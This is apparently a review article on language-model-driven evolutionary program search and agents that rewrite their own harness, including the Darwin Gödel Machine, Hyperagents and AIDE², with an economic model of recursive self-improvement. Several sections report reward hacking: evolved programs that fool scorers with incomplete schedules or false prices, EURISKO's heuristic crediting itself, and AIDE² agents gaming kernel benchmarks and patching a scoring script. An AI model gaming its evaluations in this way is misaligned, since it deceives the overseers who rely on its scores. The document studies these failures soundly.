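Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The sequential method beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and tied with it on two, while independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so it and the sequential method are best regarded as about equal. Poor use of ShinkaEvolve probably doesn't explain its results, because one of its creators helped with the runs.

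The sequential method matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a much smaller budget. But on the problem of touching spheres in 11 dimensions, both simple methods reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. Some problems may need a much longer search or more expert knowledge than these tests allowed.

How people set up a problem mattered more than which method they used. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound for one inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods found the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions that were also easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. FunSearch also benefited when people changed the problem setup, although they used symmetry to make the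 search space smaller.

Hints in the prompt can also distort comparisons. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles includes advice on where to put the large ones. With that prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs, but with a plain prompt it did so in one of three.

Other tests gave similar results. On ten problems from a benchmark of difficult optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per problem, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides weak evidence that a more elaborate system can be better than its rivals. It reports that an island-based system beat both ShinkaEvolve and another open-source program, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets, but a method no better than its rival would win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time.

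### Counting tokens

Gideoni's sequential method still shows the model earlier programs, which may not be worth the extra tokens in the prompt. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured token use in 600 runs across five tasks and three evolutionary systems. The evolutionary systems used an average of 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program, depending on the system and task. An independent sample, which needed only the task description, used 4,000 to 6,000.

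Researchers usually give both methods the same number of programs, so evolution gets about six times as many tokens. Oved and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed programs that had cheated the scorer. With GPT-5 mini writing the programs, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. In the other three, all on one geometry task, it was 23–28%. They repeated parts of the experiment with two other models. The table shows how far the best evolved program was ahead of the best independent sample, as a range across the three systems:

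| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles (geometry) | 23–28% | 17–26% | Not tested |
| Circle packing | 1–4% | 1–7% | Not tested |
| Cloudcast (sending data between data centres) | −1–5% | Not tested | 53–59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2–4% | Not tested | 15–25% |
| PRISM (running language models) | 0% | Not tested | 6–15% |

The Heilbronn problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think evolution helps on this problem because a good arrangement can be improved many times, whereas on the other tasks a fresh sample is almost as good. The Gemini results limit that conclusion, because evolution with Gemini led by more than 5% in all nine combinations on the same three tasks where it had gained almost nothing with GPT-5 mini.

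Small percentage differences can also matter. When packing 26 circles, the best published results differ by less than 0.01%, so a 4% lead would separate a record from a mediocre attempt.

Changing the unit of comparison made less difference than the paper's title suggests, and far less than removing one fraudulent program. After the audit, evolution's average lead with GPT-5 mini was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens.

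The comparison also favours sampling, as Oved and colleagues acknowledge. They had 8,000 independent samples per task and stopped each comparison when those ran out, so they used only about a fifth of the data from the evolutionary runs. By then, doubling the number of samples improved the result by less than 0.5% on three tasks and by at most 3.6% on the others, while the evolved programs were still getting better. A longer search might therefore show larger leads than those measured. Novikov and colleagues had reported that AlphaEvolve did much worse on two mathematical tasks when it always edited the initial program, which is consistent with evolution's advantage growing over a long run.

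### Editing only the best program

Hill Sampling, from Beck and colleagues, builds on earlier programs but uses no islands or archive and makes no attempt to keep the search varied. It keeps one program, asks a language model for 64 or 512 separate edits of it, and replaces it with the best edit if that scores at least as well. The method is close to Samuel's contest between one incumbent and its challengers, except that a language model can rewrite half of a program in one step, so the search may escape a point where small changes no longer help.

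In less than five hours on eight GPUs, Hill Sampling with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, set a record for packing 26 circles, using 14 rounds of 512 edits. It beat the previous published record by less than one part in 100 million, so the result is significant mainly for the simplicity of the method. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, Hill Sampling was no better than repeatedly editing the original program, and both fell well short of AlphaEvolve's result. The tests had only three runs per method.

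When Beck and colleagues used evolution strategies to update the model's weights during the search, the average score rose but the best score did not. The best scores were higher when the step size was set to zero, so that the system tested randomly altered copies of the model but never updated the model itself.

Training can raise a model's average score but make it less useful for search, because a search keeps only its best program. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 512 programs will then score about 80. If training raises the average to 60 but halves the spread, the best of 512 will score only about 75. The trained model is still better for someone who wants only one program.

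### Training during the search

TTT-Discover, which Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains the model while it searches but gives extra weight to the highest-scoring attempts. This should reduce the conflict between the average and the best result. Its best-known score is on a problem of Paul Erdős about the smallest possible overlap between a function and its complement. Lower is better:

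| System | Model | Weights change during the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | No | 0.380923 |
| Hill Sampling | Mistral Small, 24 billion weights | No | 0.380898 |
| Hill Sampling | gpt-oss-20b | No | 0.380882 |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 0.380876 |

TTT-Discover has the best result, so training during a search can work. But it used a model about six times as large as gpt-oss-20b. Replacing Mistral with gpt-oss-20b improved Hill Sampling's result by 0.000016, more than twice the remaining gap to TTT-Discover. Running both methods with the same model and budget would show how much the training adds.

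### Experiments between evaluations

In most of these systems, the model writes each program in one go and receives only its score and any other feedback from the evaluator. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of each island and lets it try out a program before submitting it, as an engineer would. Before each submission, the agent can write and run up to ten scripts, for example to create test cases, measure where the program fails or try different settings. The official test cases remain hidden from the agent.

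Peng and colleagues isolated the value of these experiments by running an otherwise identical version without them. Both versions submitted 90 programs per run. On bin packing and factory scheduling, the agents that could experiment produced better programs on average with all three language models, including when the programs were tested on new cases. They also beat OpenEvolve, though OpenEvolve could submit twice as many programs. They reached the other methods' final quality with far fewer submissions, but whether this saved money depended on the model and the budget.

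Peng and colleagues cite a similar result for SR-Scientist, an agent that looks for equations to fit scientific data. Removing its data analysis tool reduced the share of problems it fitted closely from 63.6% to 35.7% with one model, and by less with two others. Debates about data cleaning also went better when the critic could run code on the tables.

Telling a model to behave like a scientist may not produce better programs than sampling from it independently. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, write a program, test it and explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores. The agent's program for finding patterns in DNA beat a standard tool and ran 11 times as fast. Smith then removed parts of the procedure, following a preregistered plan. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent samples from the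 same model. The full procedure did worse than independent sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens.

The most successful loop gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. This result comes from one researcher working on one task, but it is consistent with the success of other simple loops. It doesn't contradict the AgenticEvolve results, which came from a comparison that removed only the agent's ability to collect new data.

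### How selection spreads scoring errors

In the transaction-scheduling task, a program must schedule 300 database transactions to finish quickly. One evolved program scored five times as high as the best independent sample. When Oved and colleagues reran it, they found that it had scheduled only three of the 300, and that the scorer did not check for missing transactions. When they counted only complete schedules, the lead of the system that had evolved the program fell from 406% to 2%.

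Evolution makes this kind of error worse because a program with a false high score becomes a parent. Suppose an archive holds 39 programs with valid scores of 1 and one program with a false score of 5. If each program were its own group, FunSearch's selection rule at T = 1 would choose the program with the false score 58% of the time. Its descendants would probably use the same trick, score just as high and be chosen in turn. In the worst run that Oved and colleagues found, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. Independent sampling can also produce a program with a false score, but later samples aren't derived from it.

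As in best-of-N, repeating the search makes a rare trick more likely to win. An incomplete schedule won only three of 120 scheduling runs, but if incomplete schedules always outscored complete ones, the best of 40 runs would be incomplete about 64% of the time.

Running the winning program again doesn't always reveal that its score is wrong. In the Cloudcast task, some programs sent all the data but gave the simulator false prices for the network connections, so a second run produced the same low bill. Oved and colleagues discovered the false prices only by comparing the programs' description of the network with the real one. Their two geometry tasks had no such failures, because the evaluator checked each arrangement of points or circles directly.

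Selection also picks out lucky programs when the scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to search for ways of organising calls to a small model on AIME problems, testing each candidate three times per question. The winners' accuracy fell by more than ten points on the next year's problems, compared with about five for a plain majority vote, which nobody had selected for its score. The winners' scores also fell when the researchers repeated the original test ten times, so part of the winners' lead had been luck. Retesting the top 20% of candidates before choosing among them led to a better winner, at about half the cost of testing every candidate that thoroughly.

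## Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people want for other purposes, but it does not change its own search procedure, which its engineers wrote. An agent's harness is also a program, so an agent that can repair other people's software can edit its own harness. An edit that makes the agent a better programmer may also improve its next edit.

### Proof before change

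*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described the strictest version of this idea. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and utility, which is typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When the searcher finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

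If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for other changes, so the proof has to show that making this change now is better than waiting for another one. A rewrite that brings a small gain now but rules out a much larger one later would not pass this test. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources. It can't get stuck on a secondary maximum as Samuel's checkers program did.

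The difficulty is finding the proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass up some useful changes. It also has to ignore changes whose proofs would take too long to find. Schmidhuber argues that this shouldn't worry us, because people can't do much without a proof either. But engineers often try out and adopt changes that they can't prove useful.

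In practice, no one can prove that a change to the code of an agent built on a language model will help. The value of a new tool for running tests, for example, depends on how a network with billions of weights will react to the tool's output on tasks that nobody has specified yet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that such a tool may even confuse the agent. They therefore test each change on a benchmark instead of attempting a proof.

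A test gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof. If an agent solves 40% of tasks on average, its score on a 60-task test has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a small improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. A test also measures only how well the agent performs now, whereas Schmidhuber's proof covers the effect of a change on all later rewrites.

Lenat's EURISKO had already relied on testing when it changed its own problem-solving rules, or heuristics. Lenat reported that one new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. It could do this because the heuristics had access to the records that determined their ratings.

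### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with an archive that contains one simple coding agent. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
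4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on 50 more if the child can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents face 200 tasks in total.
5. The archive stores every child that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Every agent always has some chance of becoming a parent, roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has. In a simplified version, each agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.30. The weaker agent is three times as likely to be chosen, which steers the search toward agents that have not yet been built on.

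Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits. It also powered the agents during the SWE-bench tests, while o3-mini did so on Polyglot. The table includes tests of the final agents with other models and on the benchmark that they had not evolved on:

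| Agent and test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved and tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Same agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Same agent with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Same agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved and tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Same agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one that evolved there, so at least some of its improvements applied beyond SWE-bench. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved so little on SWE-bench that the gain could be due to chance.

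The starting harness seriously limited performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better in it than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The original editing tool could only view or replace whole files, while the evolved version could view particular lines and replace particular strings. Changes like this probably explain much of the gain, and they will help less where engineers have already made them.

The evolved agents also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, which is best-of-N inside the harness. This uses more computation per task than a single attempt, so the table doesn't compare the agents at equal compute.

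Selection inflated the best agent's Polyglot score. The agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues tested two parts of the method by removing each in turn. In one version, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements to the agents never improved the editor. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other version kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so a bad edit made later progress harder. The full method scored higher than both versions on both benchmarks. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

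A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model calls. In a side experiment, one variant raised its score without fixing the problem the score was supposed to measure.

### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine tends to select high-scoring parents, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) tested that assumption. Suppose agent A scores 0.50 and its descendants average 0.45, while agent B scores 0.40 and its descendants average 0.55. Selection by score favours A, even though B is the better parent.

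Wang and colleagues want to know how good the best agent in a line will be when the search ends. They estimate this by pooling the test results of an agent and all its descendants:

estimate = passes in the whole line / (passes + failures in the whole line)

If A and B have each attempted 20 tasks and each one's descendants have attempted 80, the estimates are 46/100 for A and 52/100 for B. The system also tests strong agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average and moves it towards the score of the best agent in the line.

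With so few tests, B's lead could be luck, so the system uses *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random success rate for each line from the range that fits the line's results, then extends the line with the highest draw. At the start of the search, it would pick B about 80% of the time. The ranges narrow as the budget runs down, and with a quarter of the budget left, it would pick B about 95% of the time.

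The system also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually gives each working child agent 60 tests, so 800 tests would cover about 13 agents. With Wang and colleagues' rule, 800 tests are enough for about 55 agents, and their system can stop testing a poor agent after a few failures.

They checked the estimate by measuring how well it predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, leaving out the branch that contained the best one. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, with more weight given to agents with more tests, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the scores that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses. When every agent counted equally, the correlations were closer, at 0.51 and 0.41, although the gap was still large on Polyglot, at 0.87 and 0.36. An agent's own score is therefore a fairly weak guide to how well its descendants will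 do, but how much better the pooled estimate is depends on how the agents are weighted.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine produced only slightly better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine. With 800 tests each, the two methods reached 56.7% and 53.3% respectively on the SWE-bench tasks, both starting from 40%, and 30.5% and 27.1% on Polyglot. Each gap amounts to two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as much processor time on SWE-bench and about a seventh as much on Polyglot, but part of that saving came from running tests and edits in parallel.

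In a longer search with 8,000 tests, an agent based on GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4% on the full SWE-bench Verified. On tasks from another version of the benchmark that were not used in the search, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved about one task fewer with the same model, scoring 39.6%.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of choosing parents but changed the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems usually edited an agent after looking at one failed attempt. This system can compare the agent's failures on different tasks. If a failed attempt depended on five parts of the harness, any of them could be faulty. If the agent also failed a task that used only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the editor only has to check those two. The system can also compare a failed attempt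 with another agent's attempt at the same task.

This method raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the same harness, but that result is hard to interpret without its score in the original harness.

### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change every part of its own improvement process. A fixed procedure turns the test logs into an instruction for the next edit. This limit matters less when the tasks involve programming, since an agent that gets better at them will probably carry out the instruction better. But an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

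*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts both jobs into one editable program. A *task agent* solves the problems, and a *meta agent* reads the archive and past results and rewrites the program, including its own part.

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and methods for solving tasks | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that decides what to change | Fixed | Editable |
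| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tests and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed |

If the system cannot edit its tests, it cannot use the trick that worked in EURISKO, where a heuristic could raise its own rating by editing the record the rating was based on. It also means the system can only get better at whatever the tests measure.

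On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although their starting design was not specific to programming. They improved more than earlier methods at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and at designing rewards for training robots. Some meta agents added a lasting memory and a record of how past versions had performed.

The best evidence that the improver itself got better comes from a transfer test. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and used them to create agents for grading olympiad mathematics. The transferred hyperagents still produced better graders. When the researchers separated the two parts, nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which had apparently learned something about improving agents that was not specific to the original tasks. Zhang and colleagues say this does not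 yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE²

Weco AI, which builds a research agent called AIDE, applied the same idea to AI research in September 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness.

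The research agent sees a public score while it works and then submits one solution. The system marks that solution on hidden data. A harness's grade is the average of these hidden marks across all the tasks:

g(a) = (mark on task 1 + … + mark on task T) / T

The system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Every version of the harness gets the same budget per task, so none can raise its grade just by using a larger budget.

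The run started with a simplified version of AIDE that scored 0.703. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the score to 0.778. The company's production agent, which people had spent two years developing, scored 0.749. In two repeat runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If 99 rewrites were all as good as the original and their grades differed only by chance, the best grade so far would still rise about four times on average. Better evidence is that the final agent from the main run matched or beat the production agent on each of four benchmarks that the system had not used for selection. One test, unlike any of the selection tasks, was to speed up and improve a physics-based weather forecast. The final agent found much the same effective changes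 in all three attempts, while the production agent reached a comparable solution at most once.

Version 47, named after the step that produced it, did better than the final version on the weather task and on a set of machine-learning competitions. The system selects for an average grade, so it can accept a rewrite that lowers performance on some tasks.

The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one draft. The final agent maintains five strategies and, every five steps, continues its best solution under a different one. It also replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and can allow more steps on a fixed budget. Another addition was meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions with lucky scores, but Srikanth and colleagues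 found that it had never changed a choice.

One accepted change affected the scoring. For one task, the scoring script failed every test case if any case crashed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. But the repair could raise the grade without making the agent better at research, and it shows that the harness could influence the scoring on that task.

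The final agent also gamed the scorer less often. Srikanth and colleagues had each agent speed up small programs for graphics chips in isolation, then used those programs to train complete models to see whether the speedup persisted. The rate of gaming was 55% for the original agent, 39% for both version 47 and the production agent, and 32% for the final agent. With only 38 cases, the gap between 32% and 39% is about three cases.

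It isn't clear which rewrites caused the fall. One possibility is an instruction in the final agent's prompts to prefer robust solutions because they will be scored on data the model can't see. If that instruction caused most of the fall, engineers could get most of the benefit by adding it by hand.

Other evidence suggests that agents still can't reliably design other agents. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), coding agents had limited time to build agents for mathematics, science questions and programming. Only five of 39 configurations beat the average score of the corresponding human-built agent. AIDE² had the advantage of many attempts and a hidden test to choose among them.

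### Do the gains compound?

Gains compound if a better agent is also better at producing the next improvement. If the first round raises a score by 10 points and each later round gains half as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 20 points but never exceeds it. If each round gained more than the last, progress would speed up.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, notes that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement, while others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. AIDE² fits the broad definition, but in its main run the production agent made all the rewrites, not the improved agents.

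Srikanth and colleagues tested that separately in an *ignition test*. They started from version 47 and ran the outer loop for 50 steps, three times with version 47 making the rewrites and three times with the production agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with version 47 and 0.782 with the production agent. The runs with version 47 approached their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, which could mean that version 47 improves agents faster. They call the result inconclusive, given only three runs with each agent.

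Both averages are also close to the 0.778 from the main run. Gemini 3 Flash, the model that the agents used, may not be able to score much higher on the selection tasks. In that case, even a much better improver would finish with about the same grade, and the difference would show only in how fast it got there.

The evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine is more encouraging, since its scores kept rising after those of the version with a fixed editor had levelled off. This result and the transfer test for hyperagents suggest that some improvements also make a system better at improving itself. Neither result shows that successive gains get larger.

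All these systems change the harness and leave the model's weights alone, which limits how much they can improve. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let one fixed model rewrite both its harness and the strategy for rewriting it. Progress rose by 15 to 39 points on four text-based games of moderate difficulty, but not at all on NetHack, the hardest. Zhou attributes this to the model not being capable enough and its attempts producing too little useful feedback. The gains on the other games may be unusually large, because Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning during play and a better harness could partly make up for that.

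Zhou also cites work in which automatic changes to a harness failed to beat simple ways of using more computation on each answer, and overfitted to the tasks used for selection.

A company that uses its models to develop better models can escape the limit of fixed weights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, gives a condition for such a process to keep accelerating. It uses *elasticities*, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let A be the level of a company's algorithms, C the capability of its AI and R its effective research effort. Suppose that

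speed of progress in A is proportional to R^a × A^b

where b is below 1. If C rises with A at elasticity c, and R rises with C at elasticity r, then R is proportional to A^(r·c). The speed of progress is then proportional to A^(b + a·r·c). Growth accelerates when that exponent is above 1, because the speed then rises faster than A itself. Rearranging gives the condition

a/(1 − b) × r × c > 1

The first factor is the return to research. A company can have a strong effect at one point in the cycle and still fall short. For example, its models might write most of its code but contribute little to research effort because a shortage of available computers delays experiments.

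The least certain number is r, the effect of more capable AI on research effort. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Using rough estimates for the other numbers, they find that r must exceed 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. In their example, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

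They compare this with an estimate that AI had made research four times as productive. They think that figure is very likely too high, but even if it were right, it would imply a gain of only 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At that rate, productivity quadruples over about 16 points. At 15% per point, it would have risen about ninefold over the same range.

This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against self-sustaining acceleration during the period the estimate covers. The threshold depends on the other estimates, and r could rise as models take over more of the research. In a note on the paper, two METR coauthors call the calibration "very loose". They list shortages of data, computing power and experiments as possible reasons for an acceleration to fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
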